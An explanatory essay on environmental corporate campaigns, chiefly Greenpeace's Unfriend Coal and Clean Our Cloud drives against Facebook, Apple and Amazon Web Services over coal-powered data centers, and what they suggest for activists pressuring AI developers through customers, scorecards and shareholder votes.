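# Environmental campaigns against tech and energy firms as models for AI advocacy

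## How outsiders put pressure on companies

A corporate campaign is an organized effort by outsiders to change a company's conduct by pressuring it directly rather than through legislation. Environmental groups have run such campaigns for decades. Since 2010, they and like-minded investors have aimed many of them at technology and energy companies, working through customers, published rankings, shareholder votes, board elections, sales of shares, banks and building permits. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence now want to use the same methods on AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

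Corporate campaigns came out of the labor movement. *Corporate campaigns determining the scale of the ask*, an essay on how much campaigners should demand, traces them to a fight between an American textile workers' union and the manufacturer J.P. Stevens from 1976 to 1980. The essay lists fair-trade and environmental groups among those that later used the method.

### What a campaign consists of

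The target of a campaign is the company that campaigners publicly name and that can end the campaign by agreeing to their demands. It need not be the company doing the damage. When Greenpeace campaigned against Facebook and Apple over coal, electric utilities were burning the coal and the two technology firms were buying the electricity.

The demand is the change campaigners want. Its wording matters because a company can promise to take safety seriously without changing what it does. A demand that names a specific action and a deadline is harder to satisfy with a public statement alone.

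Campaigns put pressure on a company by threatening something it needs, such as sales, votes, capital or permits. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston writes that these campaigns use public awareness and corporate reputation to shift a company's incentives, and warns that shifting the right ones is harder than it seems. For instance, a campaign that punishes companies for the problems they disclose gives every company a reason to disclose less.

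If the pressure works, the company makes a concession by changing its conduct or making a public promise. Few concessions are contracts, so companies keep their word mainly to avoid a renewed campaign. That threat is empty if nobody can tell whether a company has kept its promise, so campaigners need a way to check compliance.

Setting demands and tracking progress looks especially difficult for AI campaigns. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that demands become outdated, so a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have an unworkable demand two years later. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he adds that road-safety campaigners can count deaths, but nobody can see a fall in the risk of extinction. He is writing about movements that put pressure on lawmakers, but anyone putting pressure on a company faces the same difficulty. Narrow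 demands reduce it, because anyone can see whether a developer has published a test report or let in an outside evaluator, even if nobody can see how much safer the world is as a result.

To a first approximation, a company concedes when it expects to lose more by holding out than by conceding. The company has to guess at both losses. The first depends on how many people join the campaign, and the second includes the risk that yielding once will attract another campaign. This comparison leaves out executives' consciences, but it explains why campaigns tend to do well when they ask for something with a small and predictable cost. Publishing a test report costs an AI developer little, but holding back a model for a year could make it lose its place in the market, and it's hard to see what boycott could threaten a loss of that size.

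### Private politics

The Stanford economist David Baron calls contests of this kind private politics. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes private politics as a strategic competition in which an activist tries to force a company to change its practices without relying on lawmaking or law enforcement. The two sides bargain directly, and their settlement is in effect a private rule. In public politics, by contrast, campaigners lobby legislators or regulators, and government decides the outcome.

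An activist group has no official power over a company. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) attributes its bargaining strength to the possibility that the public will support the cause. That possibility is enough, because a company may settle before anyone stops buying. Game theorists therefore divide a boycott into two stages. In one, members of the public decide whether and when to join, and each person who joins early gives the others some evidence that the complaint is serious. In the other, the activist and the company bargain over a settlement, each with an estimate of how the boycott would go.

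According to Baron, a good campaign target sells to consumers who can easily switch to a rival, as drivers can with gasoline. It does some harm to third parties, such as pollution, and operates in several countries, so that its conduct in one can provoke protest in another. A company with a combative manner is also a better target. A maker of machine tools, which sells only to other businesses, is much safer. The issue also has to be simple to state, morally compelling and attractive to the media.

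It is difficult to say how often this pressure works. Baron judges the studies of boycotts and share prices largely inconclusive. Davidson, Worrell and El-Jelly (1995) found that share prices fell on the announcement of 40 boycotts, while Koku, Akhigbe and Springer (1997) found that the market value of 54 targets rose. People remember the boycotts that succeeded, but Baron suspects that most fail. Counting campaigns can also understate the effect of pressure, because it misses companies that change their policies early to avoid becoming targets, much as Congress rewrites a bill when it expects a veto.

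Private pressure might also change what companies say more than what they do. Hiatt et al. studied how American oil and gas firms responded to climate activism. Public politics, where activists work through government, led the firms to adopt new internal practices. Private politics, where activists target companies directly, led them to work on how they presented themselves to outsiders. Firms under heavy pressure of one kind also responded less to the other. The study covers only one industry, and campaigners object to that industry's main product, so conceding would have cost these firms about as much as it could cost any company. A company that can meet a demand without giving up its business may well behave differently. Still, the finding is a good reason to treat a company's promise as weaker evidence of success than a measured change.

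Activists can cooperate with companies as well as confront them, and *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) distinguishes between these strategies. The two approaches can reinforce each other, since executives have more reason to negotiate with a moderate group when a radical one is picketing the building.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the most useful terms for describing this pressure. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) argues that people who are unhappy with a firm, an organization or a country can respond through exit, which means leaving without trying to fix things, or voice, which means staying and trying to change them by complaint, protest or proposal.

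Nearly everyone who deals with a company can put pressure on it by leaving or by speaking up. A customer can switch to a competitor or write an angry letter. An employee can resign or sign a petition. For shareholders, the two options are called divestment and engagement. Divestment is selling, or refusing to buy, a company's shares or bonds because of what it does. In engagement, investors keep their shares and hold talks with the company to ask it to change.

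Hirschman saw that exit and voice interfere with each other. A complaint carries more weight from somebody who could leave, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most go early and the ones who remain complain less. Climate-minded investors have argued over exactly this. If they sell their oil shares, they lose their votes, and someone less troubled by oil buys them. (Whether the sale costs the company anything is a separate matter, which turns on its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding it.)

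Campaigners often have neither exit nor voice. An environmental group may be neither a customer nor a shareholder of the company it is pressing, so it can't stop buying from the company or vote its shares. Much of a campaign's work is persuading customers and shareholders to do so. A guide from the NetGain Partnership for investors and civil society organizations describes how civil society organizations have worked with shareholder advocates, fiduciaries and securities analysts, with climate change as its main example.

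### How a listed company is governed

A listed company is one whose shares the public can buy on a stock exchange. A share is a small piece of ownership and usually carries one vote.

Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than run the company themselves. The board oversees strategy and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders vote for directors at an annual meeting, where they also vote on matters such as executive pay and the choice of auditor. A shareholder who wants to raise another issue can put a resolution on the ballot, called a shareholder proposal. In the United States these proposals are usually advisory, so the board may lawfully ignore even one that wins a majority, but doing so tends to annoy the shareholders who elect the board.

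Hardly any shareholders attend a company's shareholder meeting. Before the meeting, the company sends them a document listing the candidates and resolutions, and they return a form authorizing someone else to cast their votes as they direct. This authorization is called a proxy, and the process is called proxy voting. Most board elections have as many candidates as seats, so a dissatisfied shareholder can do little except vote against a director or withhold support. In a proxy fight, a shareholder nominates rival candidates and asks other shareholders to elect them instead of the company's.

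The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) calls votes against directors perhaps the most neglected tool that responsible investors have, and also the most robust, since shareholders use them to help decide who sits on the board rather than just asking the board to act, as they do with a proposal.

Pension funds, insurers and, above all, fund managers hold most of the votes at large American companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the most important managers. They mainly sell index funds, which hold every company on a list such as the S&P 500 in fixed proportions. Millions of savers own the funds, but the manager normally votes the shares, and together the three hold roughly a fifth of a typical large American company. A campaign will find it very hard to win a majority if all three oppose it. Since 2022 they have begun to let some clients choose how their portion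 of the shares is voted, which slightly reduces the managers' control.

If an index fund's manager dislikes a company's conduct, the fund cannot sell its shares (what Hirschman calls "exit") and can only press the company to change ("voice"). The fund also owns other companies that the conduct may harm. Coffee's *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism* builds on this to distinguish campaigns about one firm's performance from campaigns about systematic risk, which affects the whole portfolio. An investor with such a broad portfolio may gain from making one company pay to cut its emissions if those emissions would have cost the other companies more. The same reasoning would apply to an AI accident that damaged banks or power grids.

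So far, though, investors appear to want growth from AI. When the communications firm Edelman Smithfield surveyed more than 300 institutional investors, they ranked faster AI-related growth than competitors as the top AI-related reason to invest, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* (2026). Shareholders can use their votes to push a company to speed up as well as to slow down.

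A company's voting rules can limit the power of shareholder proposals. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, have multi-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others. This makes it harder for an outside proposal to win a majority, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The same article reports that Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that tried to hold banks and large emitters to their net-zero promises through investor pressure, has closed. The group concluded that the approach "only works at the margins" without broader legal and regulatory action.

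### Why AI advocates study environmental campaigns

People worried about AI risk have mostly worked from the inside, as researchers at AI developers or advisers to governments. Some of their gains proved fragile, and a number of them have begun to consider outside pressure. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article for the news site Transformer, Key (2025) presents several who take climate activism as a model. The writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that nobody in 1970 needed a complete climate plan to start campaigning, and that AI safety advocates should copy what works for climate activists: "panic, lobbying, and outrage." Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab draws a different lesson, that the climate movement benefits from using many tactics at once, from street protest to activist shareholding, toward one agreed goal.

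Environmental campaigns are an imperfect model for AI advocacy in some ways. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent a career on climate change, points out that the climate has billions of emitters while advanced AI has a handful of developers, which should make AI the easier problem to address. But restraint is harder to argue for with AI than with fossil fuels, because AI's promised benefits include curing cancer.

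The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that the approach would help. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), he predicts that a climate-style shaming campaign would most harm the companies most easily shamed, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies slowed down, the lead would pass to firms that cared less about safety. Advocates would also lose the goodwill of companies that fund safety teams and give those teams access to the latest models. Felix de Simone, an organizer at the advocacy group PauseAI US who started out in environmental policy, rejects the premise, arguing that all the leading developers are in the same race and that sorting them into good and bad lets the industry set the terms.

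Alexander's objection is serious for tactics that rely on embarrassing companies. It is weaker against tactics that affect every developer equally, or that work without embarrassment, such as unseating a director or getting a building permit refused.

### Three questions to ask of any tactic

Three questions help in judging a particular tactic: what the company needs that the campaign can threaten, who controls it, and how the company can protect it. The answers differ by type of pressure. The broader argument over whether AI is like climate change doesn't settle much about any one tactic.

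| What the company needs | Who holds it | How the company can shield it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Consumers and business customers | Long contracts, or a product with no close substitute |
| Votes | Shareholders, especially large fund managers | Multi-class shares, or no stock-market listing |
| Capital | Banks and buyers of shares and bonds | Less choosy investors, or its own profits |
| Permits and insurance for buildings | Public officials and insurers | Another site, or another insurer |

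Companies can also protect themselves before or during a campaign. Baron lists four responses: give in, negotiate, fight back in the media, or build a reputation for responsibility in advance. Such a reputation can backfire. After BP had presented itself as the green oil company, a Greenpeace campaigner said that the brand motivated the group to make BP fulfill its implicit promises. An AI developer that advertises its concern for safety takes the same risk, which a rival that never claimed to care avoids.

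## Greenpeace against Facebook and Apple over coal-powered data centers

Between 2010 and 2013, Greenpeace ran two campaigns to stop technology companies from powering their data centers with coal. Unfriend Coal targeted Facebook, and Clean Our Cloud mainly targeted Apple. Both companies eventually promised to use renewable energy. Facebook made its promise five months before its shares began trading in May 2012, so the campaign can't have worked through votes at a public shareholder meeting, though the upcoming share sale may have given Facebook its own reason to settle the dispute.

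### Unfriend Coal

In January 2010 Facebook, which had until then rented space in other companies' data centers, announced that it would build its own in Prineville, Oregon. Barnard (2010), in *Greenpeace not LOL over Facebook footprint*, described Prineville as a timber town of 10,000 people in the county with Oregon's worst unemployment. Facebook liked the town's cool nights and dry air. Most data centers used nearly as much electricity for cooling as for computing, and Facebook hoped that by using outside air it would need only 15% as much for cooling as for computing. But the local utility, PacifiCorp, got 58% of its power from coal. It also sold a greener option at a higher price, which Facebook would not say whether it planned to buy.

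Greenpeace responded in February with a protest group on Facebook itself. It asked members to demand that the site run entirely on renewable energy, and reminded them that Facebook had backed down before when users objected to privacy changes. People could take part without leaving Facebook, which Hirschman's terms would make voice without exit. This suited a service that people found hard to give up because their friends were on it. Kumi Naidoo, Greenpeace's executive director, said that Greenpeace had singled out Facebook for its global reach, especially among the young, according to Electricity Forum's *Greenpeace wants Facebook off coal power*.

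Greenpeace's early numbers were sloppy. It first wrote that more than 83% of PacifiCorp's capacity came from "coal, geothermal, and natural gas", which combined a renewable source with two fossil fuels. It later posted a correction that put coal at almost 60%. Electricity Forum nevertheless reported that Greenpeace said the utility used 83% coal. In the same article, Facebook spokesman Barry Schnitt denied that the company "chose coal", saying it had picked Prineville for the climate.

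In September Naidoo wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking for a plan to phase out coal. *Greenpeace, Facebook & the Media Megaphone* (2010), an article in the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, pointed out that the letter contained nothing new but had still won Greenpeace more headlines. It also accused Greenpeace of omitting what data center operators had said at an industry conference, which was that renewable power was expensive, hard to scale and unavailable from many utilities. Greenpeace's own web hosting did not yet meet the standard it was setting for Facebook.

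That autumn Facebook announced a second data center, in a part of North Carolina that ran mainly on coal and nuclear power. Greenpeace's demands then became more specific. By February 2011, according to KQED's *Greenpeace Urges Facebook to "Unfriend Coal"*, it wanted Facebook to be coal-free by 2021, be open about its carbon footprint, lobby for clean energy, and make a public commitment by Earth Day, April 22. Schnitt replied that Facebook agreed with many of these goals but could not make promises about 2021, because the company had not existed ten years earlier. Greenpeace also made a much easier request, that Facebook adopt a policy of favoring places with renewable energy when choosing where to build.

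Facebook made no commitment by Earth Day, but that April it launched the Open Compute Project, sharing its designs for energy-efficient servers and buildings. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to share energy-efficiency technology developed for data centers* (2011) dates the company's efficiency work to two years earlier, before Greenpeace targeted it. Greenpeace welcomed the designs but argued that as long as the power came from coal, efficiency would merely slow the growth of emissions.

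The same month, Greenpeace published its first full scorecard of the industry. In *How dirty is your data?*, Cook and Van Horn estimated that Facebook got 53.2% of its data center electricity from coal. Of the ten companies they rated, only Apple had a higher share, at 54.5%, while Yahoo's was 18.3%. They also gave Facebook an F for its choice of sites and a D for transparency.

### What Facebook agreed to

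Facebook and Greenpeace announced a settlement on December 15, 2011, and Greenpeace ended the campaign the same day. The text, which survives as Greenpeace's *Facebook Statement*, is barely a page long and contains no figures and no dates. It can be set against what Greenpeace had asked for:

| Demand | What Facebook gave |
|---|---|
| Coal-free by 2021 | A goal of running all its operations on clean and renewable energy, with no deadline |
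| A siting policy that favors renewable energy | A policy stating a preference for access to clean and renewable energy |
| Openness about its carbon footprint | Nothing |
| Lobbying for clean energy | Talks with its utilities, and joint appeals with Greenpeace to other large energy users and producers |

Facebook also promised to keep researching efficiency and clean energy. Greenpeace agreed to promote the Open Compute Project to other companies and publicly recognize those that led in sharing efficient designs. The two also agreed to host discussions with energy experts and develop ways for Facebook's users to save energy at home.

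Facebook kept its coal-heavy sites in Oregon and North Carolina, as InformationWeek's *Facebook Makes Peace With Greenpeace* noted, and only formalized a preference for cleaner ones in future. Greenpeace admitted in its victory announcement that coal was "still a feature of Facebook for now". Eco-Business' *Greenpeace declares victory over Facebook data centers* found the agreement short on quantifiable goals and partly made up of things Facebook was already doing, and judged the siting policy perhaps its most substantial commitment. That judgment seems right, but the policy was also the easiest of Greenpeace's main demands to meet, because a preference requires nothing until the company next chooses a site, and even then the company decides how much weight to give it.

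The number of people it took to win the campaign is uncertain. Greenpeace claimed more than 700,000 supporters in 14 countries and a world record for the most comments on Facebook in one day, in a press release carried by Common Dreams as *Facebook Commits to Clean Energy Future* (2011). The campaign's page had a little over 180,000 followers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook, Greenpeace call truce over 'dirty data'*. The larger figure may combine several pages, petitions and languages. Either way, it mostly counts clicks. Facebook had no reason to fear that these people would close their accounts, but it had reason to be tired of them because they were organizing on its own product, where its staff, advertisers and journalists could watch.

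### How the scorecards worked

Few of the companies published how much electricity their data centers used, so Greenpeace estimated it. For each company it took a sample of data centers, mostly ones less than five years old, and estimated the most power each could draw, in megawatts. It multiplied that figure by the share of coal in the local utility's or grid's electricity. Then it added up the results and divided by the company's total:

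*coal score = sum of (each site's megawatts × its coal share) ÷ sum of all sites' megawatts*

According to The Register (2011), Greenpeace's calculation for Facebook assumed 40 megawatts for the Prineville data center, about 63% of it from coal, and combined that site with the one under construction in North Carolina and five rented data centers.

Greenpeace gave companies letter grades as well as percentages. In 2011 it graded them on transparency, siting and efforts to reduce the harm. Companies earned a better siting grade for a written policy, a pattern of building near renewable power and a commitment to give up coal and nuclear energy. *How Clean is Your Cloud?*, the following year's edition (Cook, 2012), covered 14 companies and added a grade for investing in renewable energy and lobbying for it. The grades let Greenpeace reward a promise long before any wind farm was built. Facebook's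 siting grade, for example, rose from an F to a B within four months of the agreement.

Coal scores are percentages, so a company can lower its score without burning less coal. For example, if a company's data centers draw 100 megawatts, 60% of it from coal, and it adds a 50-megawatt site that runs on hydropower, its coal score falls to 40%. Something like this happened with Facebook. Its coal score fell from 53.2% to 39.4% between the 2011 and 2012 editions, while its clean energy score rose from 13.8% to 36.4%. Greenpeace attributed most of Facebook's renewable energy to a new data center in Luleå, Sweden. The Oregon and North Carolina sites were still on the same grids.

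Greenpeace also classed nuclear power as dirty, although reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide. A company on a nuclear-heavy grid could therefore get a poor clean energy score despite fairly low emissions. The classification was defensible for an organization that opposes nuclear power, but it meant that the scorecard did not rank companies by climate damage.

By estimating what companies hid, Greenpeace got around Johnston's worry that pressure campaigns discourage disclosure. It sent its estimates to the companies before publication and printed them if no better figures came back, so a company that wanted a better score had to disclose its own. In 2011 Google and Amazon both said the estimates were wrong but declined to supply other figures, and Greenpeace published anyway. In the fight with Apple, the main issue became whether Greenpeace would believe the figures the company disclosed.

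### Clean Our Cloud, and the size of one building

Apple had spent about $1 billion on a data center in Maiden, North Carolina, to run iCloud, its online storage service. The electricity came from Duke Energy, which relied mainly on coal and nuclear plants. In its April 2012 scorecard, Greenpeace gave Apple an F for siting and Ds in every other category. It estimated that the solar panels and fuel cells Apple was building at Maiden would cover only about 10% of the site's demand.

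Apple responded on the day of publication, April 17. It said that the site would draw about 20 megawatts at full capacity, a fifth of Greenpeace's estimate of 100, and that on-site generation would supply more than 60% of that. Apple had never published the site's power demand before.

Greenpeace defended its 100-megawatt estimate by showing how it was calculated. It assumed one megawatt of computing for every $15 million invested, or about 66 megawatts for $1 billion, then added half as much again for cooling and other overheads. The trade journalist Rich Miller (2012), in *Apple: Greenpeace's Cloud Math is Busted*, pointed out an obvious flaw. Part of Apple's spending had gone on solar panels and fuel cells, which ordinary data centers don't have, so Greenpeace was treating money spent on clean energy as evidence of greater demand for coal power. Greenpeace also cited the building's 500,000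 square feet, but Miller replied that servers occupied only about 184,000 of them.

Greenpeace (2012) then obtained Apple's state permits for 24 backup diesel generators, with a combined capacity of 54 megawatts. Based on the permit application, it estimated normal demand at 75% of that capacity, or 41 megawatts. This was twice what Apple had told the press, and Greenpeace accused the company of misleading the public. The permits also weakened Greenpeace's own case, since 41 megawatts was far below its earlier figure of 100.

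In July, Greenpeace's *A Clean Energy Road Map for Apple* (Cook, 2012) addressed the point about solar spending by deducting $100 million from the investment. It also used a lower allowance for overheads, and the two changes brought the estimate to 81 megawatts. Data Center Knowledge objected that operators normally install enough generators to power the whole building, plus some spares, and took the same permits to imply a maximum of just over 35 megawatts.

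| Estimate of Maiden's full demand | Megawatts | Share covered by on-site renewables |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, April 2012 | 20 | More than 60% |
| Data Center Knowledge, from the generator permits | Just over 35 | About 40% |
| Greenpeace, from the generator permits | 41 | 35% |
| Greenpeace, July 2012 | 81 | 22% |
| Greenpeace, April 2012 | 100 | 10% |

(The 10% counts only the generation Apple had announced by April. The 40% divides the 14.2 megawatts of average output that Greenpeace derived from Apple's own figures by 35.)

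Apple's figure may well have covered only the first phase of the building, and Greenpeace's method was too crude to support the claims it based on it. The true figure at the time was probably much nearer to Apple's. Anyone who scores AI developers on things they keep secret, such as computing power or unpublished test results, will have the same difficulty making accurate estimates. A bad estimate can force a company to publish a better one, but it also gives the company an easy way to discredit the campaign.

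The protests continued during this dispute. Activists stopped a coal train bound for a Duke plant in North Carolina, according to Judge, in *Greenpeace Activists Picket Apple HQ In "iPod" Survival Dome*. On the night of May 14, they projected supporters' messages onto a wall of Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California. By then, more than 215,000 people had signed a petition, Greenpeace (2012) reported. The next day, two activists locked themselves inside a survival pod made to look like a giant iPod, and police pried them out and arrested them, according to IndustryWeek's *Greenpeace Members Arrested in Apple 'Cloud' Demo*.

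On May 17 Apple announced that it would build a second solar farm near Maiden, doubling its planned solar capacity. It said the Maiden site would run entirely on renewable energy by the end of 2012 and all three of its data centers would be coal-free. Peter Oppenheimer, the chief financial officer, told Reuters he knew of no other company that produced energy on-site at such a scale, in a report Eco-Business carried under the title *Apple to use only green power for main data center*.

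Greenpeace didn't end the campaign this time. In its July rescoring, Apple's siting grade rose from F to D, and its grades for efficiency and renewable energy rose from D to C. Apple's coal score fell from 55.1% to 33.5%, partly because Greenpeace now counted a California data center as fully renewable based on Apple's stated plans. Apple's transparency grade stayed at D, and Greenpeace gave it no credit for disclosing its expected demand. Data Center Knowledge thought this was unfair because Greenpeace kept asking for numbers and then refused to believe them.

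Cook's doubts about how Apple would reach 100% were better founded. A renewable energy certificate is a tradable document showing that someone generated a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and whoever holds it may claim to have used that electricity. State filings suggested that Apple was selling Duke both the power from its panels and the certificates. Duke could then count the certificates toward its own legal quota for renewables while Apple told the public that its data center was solar-powered. Apple also planned to buy other certificates to cover the remaining demand. Cook argued that this would let Apple claim to use renewable energy without reducing the coal Duke burned. The fuel cells raised a similar doubt because they would run on ordinary natural gas while someone else fed an equal volume of gas from organic waste into a pipeline, possibly across the country.

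In March 2013 Apple reported that its Maiden data center was running on 100% renewable energy. Greenpeace responded that the company had made "real progress" but still had plenty left to do.

### What the campaigns caused

Apple announced its plans two days after the arrests at its headquarters, which was too little time to buy 100 acres, design a solar farm and plan its financing. KQED's report *Trendspotting* concluded the following week that the plans had obviously been in development for many months and that Greenpeace had at most nudged Apple toward greater openness.

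The timing of the permits shows that Clean Our Cloud did not cause the first solar farm. Catawba County had approved the groundwork by October 2011, and Platt (2011) reported on November 1 that crews were already clearing the land. *Apple Receives Regulatory Approval for 20-Megawatt Solar Farm* (MacRumors, 2012) reports that state regulators took up the application for the farm itself on May 14, 2012. Activists climbed into the pod the next day.

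An effect from Greenpeace's earlier criticism is harder to rule out. AppleInsider's *Apple planning solar farm opposite NC data center* observed at the time that the 2011 scorecard, which ranked Apple as the heaviest user of coal, came out six months before the county permit. That is long enough for a rich company to change its plans, but nobody outside Apple has shown that it did, and Apple had other motives. Fortune (2013) quoted the view that Apple had a "powerful and potentially fragile consumer brand" to protect as it moved into online services. Solar power also brought in money, because Duke paid more for it than industrial customers paid for ordinary electricity.

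Greenpeace ran no dedicated campaign against Google on the scale of those against Facebook and Apple, yet by April 2011 Google had signed a long-term contract for 114 megawatts of wind power in Iowa. A large technology company could evidently decide to buy renewable energy without facing a campaign of that scale, which weakens the case for crediting the campaigns with Facebook's and Apple's purchases. It doesn't eliminate that case, because Google knew that Greenpeace was scoring the whole industry.

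The evidence that the campaign had an effect is stronger for disclosure. In April 2011 Greenpeace gave Google an F for transparency, and late that year Google published its energy use and emissions for the first time. Apple revealed Maiden's expected demand within hours of a Greenpeace scorecard that misstated it. Facebook, which had conceded nothing on disclosure in December 2011, later published its carbon footprint for that year. The footprint took more than five months to compile and verify, according to NRDC, an American environmental group that was working with Facebook on an energy-saving app. Facebook was also becoming a listed company, and investors were asking many firms for such figures, so Greenpeace can't claim all the credit. But the timing of Apple's disclosure is hard to explain except as a response to Greenpeace.

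Apple's plans for Prineville, where it was building near Facebook, are the best evidence that Clean Our Cloud changed where electricity came from. A spokesman for the local coal-burning utility had said that Apple would buy ordinary power from it and add renewable energy certificates. After Greenpeace attacked that arrangement, Apple said in May that it was working with two utilities and several generators to buy wind, hydro and geothermal power from local sources. Cook called this a promising change. But the utility may have been describing an early stage of talks that would have ended the same way without the campaign.

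Facebook's Open Compute Project predated the settlement, and the efficiency work behind it predated the whole campaign. The Luleå site was public by October 2011, two months before the agreement, and Facebook said that renewable supply had been a key factor in choosing it. The campaign almost certainly led Facebook to adopt a written siting policy, since Greenpeace had specifically asked for one, Facebook had not had one before, and it appeared in a document the two negotiated together. It is much less clear how many megawatts of demand the policy shifted to cleaner sites, because Facebook was already looking at such sites when it signed.

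### What became of the promises

The companies' promises grew firmer for several years. Apple kept asking for renewable power after Greenpeace had moved on. Fortune (2016) reported that when Apple built near Reno, Nevada, the local utility was not used to a customer outside the energy business insisting so strongly on solar. In July 2012, Greenpeace had found no clear renewable plan for that site. Fortune (2017) reported that Greenpeace gave Facebook, Apple and Google an A each on its scorecard for 2016, while Amazon remained a more reluctant target. Apple announced in 2018 that it had reached 100% renewable electricity worldwide, and Facebook said the same of its operations for 2020, a year ahead of the deadline it had refused to accept in 2011.

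Greenpeace also wanted the companies to change the utilities that supplied them. Cook told KQED that if Apple and its peers refused to buy Duke's coal power, "Duke would have to listen", and that this would clean up the grid for everyone. At the time, Duke planned to get less than 4% of its North Carolina generation from renewables by 2030. Duke partly responded. After Google pressed for a renewable option in 2013, Duke created a program that let large customers with new demand pay extra for renewable power, and Google used it to support a 61-megawatt solar farm. The program served a few large buyers but changed little for Duke's coal plants or its other customers. Falling solar prices and state law did far more to change Duke's plans, although in July 2025 North Carolina's legislature repealed a requirement that the utility cut its carbon emissions 70% by 2030.

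A claim to use 100% renewable energy generally means that over a year a company buys as much renewable electricity as it uses. Its data center can still draw power from gas and coal plants on a windless night if the company makes up for it by buying solar power generated elsewhere at noon. Cook had objected to a cruder version of this accounting in 2012. Long-term contracts that finance new wind and solar farms do more good than certificates sold separately from the electricity, but neither guarantees that the local utility won't build another fossil fuel plant to serve a new data center.

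AI has made the companies' promises much harder to keep. Google aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, but it reported in 2025 that its 2024 emissions, by the measure it uses for that target, were 51% above the 2019 level. Its data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Clean energy purchases helped cut the emissions from that electricity by 12%, but emissions from suppliers rose. Microsoft promised in 2020 that by 2030 it would remove more carbon than it emits. In 2025 it reported emissions 23.4% above its 2020 baseline and blamed growth that included AI and cloud computing. Most of Microsoft's emissions come from its suppliers, including the makers of the concrete, steel and chips used in data centers, and Greenpeace's coal scores never counted supplier emissions.

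Meta, as Facebook's parent has been called since 2021, still matches all its electricity use with renewable purchases. It is putting its largest data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where state regulators in August 2025 allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas-fired plants, largely to supply the site. The plants will have a combined capacity of about 2,260 megawatts, compared with Greenpeace's 2011 estimate of 40 megawatts for Facebook's entire Prineville data center. Meta has said that it will match the new site's consumption with clean energy as well. The 2011 agreement doesn't rule out the Louisiana site, because Facebook promised only to prefer places with clean power and can still choose a location for its cheap land and a utility willing to build quickly.

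## Whether customers and scorecards can move AI developers

Greenpeace had several advantages in its campaigns against Facebook and Apple. Both were household brands, so criticism reached people who used their products every day. The companies could easily afford renewable power, and switching to it wouldn't change their products. Google and Yahoo were already doing better, so Greenpeace could praise them to show that its demand was realistic. Outsiders could also roughly estimate how much coal power each company used.

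Facebook and Apple both met all five conditions, so their cases can't show which ones mattered. Comparing them with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, helps answer that. Greenpeace asked AWS for much the same thing over the same years, but AWS sells mainly to other businesses.

### How Amazon Web Services held out

AWS rents out servers and storage. Its customers in 2014 included Netflix, Spotify, Pinterest and Airbnb, according to Sustainable Brands, but few of their users knew they were relying on Amazon's machines. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon's online store is as famous as Facebook. *Major AWS Customers Call for Greater Energy Transparency* (Pomerantz, 2015) reports that tens of thousands of Amazon's customers joined Greenpeace's appeals to the company.

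In Greenpeace's April 2012 scorecard, Cook estimated that AWS got 13.5% of its electricity from clean sources, compared with 36.4% for Facebook. Apple replied with its own figures, but Amazon called the report inaccurate and refused to discuss its energy use, according to WGBH's *Greenpeace released its latest report today asking, "How clean is your cloud?"* (2012). Amazon also argued that cloud computing was greener by nature than having every company run its own servers, which may well be true but doesn't address a complaint about coal.

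The same thing happened two years later, when Greenpeace gave AWS failing grades for transparency, commitment to renewable energy and efforts to obtain it (DiBenedetto, 2014, *Greenpeace Slams Amazon on Dirty Energy Use*). Amazon again said the numbers were wrong, and Greenpeace replied that Amazon had refused to supply the correct ones. According to DatacenterDynamics, Amazon gave specific figures for only one site, in Ireland.

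AWS gave way in November 2014, when it added a line to one of its web pages stating a long-term commitment to 100% renewable energy, without a date or a plan. The pledge came 43 months after Greenpeace's first full scorecard in April 2011, compared with eight months for Facebook's and 13 for Apple's. Greenpeace called AWS's pledge a potential breakthrough and immediately asked for figures on energy use and emissions, a definition of "renewable", and a plan for Virginia, where AWS had about half its servers and the local utility got 2% of its electricity from renewables.

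Business customers then made similar requests. In June 2015, 19 of them, including Tumblr, Hootsuite and the Huffington Post, wrote to AWS. They praised the pledge and asked the company to publish its energy and carbon footprints, explain how it would obtain renewable power, and state what it counted as renewable. Pomerantz reported that AWS had told the Huffington Post it did not release energy data even to customers. A week earlier, according to Darrow (2015) in *More Amazon customers push cloud giant to increase renewable energy use*, Netflix had said it wanted its data center suppliers to commit to 100% clean energy, at the very least by buying renewable energy credits. Greenpeace thought little of such credits, so Netflix, one of AWS's largest customers, was asking for less than the campaigners were.

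Fehrenbacher (2015), in *Netflix is pushing for clean energy for its network*, suggested that pressure from large customers could be a major reason for Amazon's pledge. The timing doesn't settle this, because the public requests came more than six months after the pledge, and although some customers had also complained privately, nobody has said when they started. Amazon also had other reasons to make the pledge. Its three main rivals in the scorecards had already made the same promise, and the price of solar power had fallen 80% since 2008, according to Cook and Pomerantz (2015), in *Clicking Clean*.

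By 2017 AWS's grades had risen in every area except transparency:

| Greenpeace scorecard | Transparency | Commitment and siting | Efficiency | Obtaining and lobbying for renewables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | F | F | D | F |
| May 2015 | F | C | D | D |
| January 2017 | F | D | C | C for obtaining, B for lobbying |

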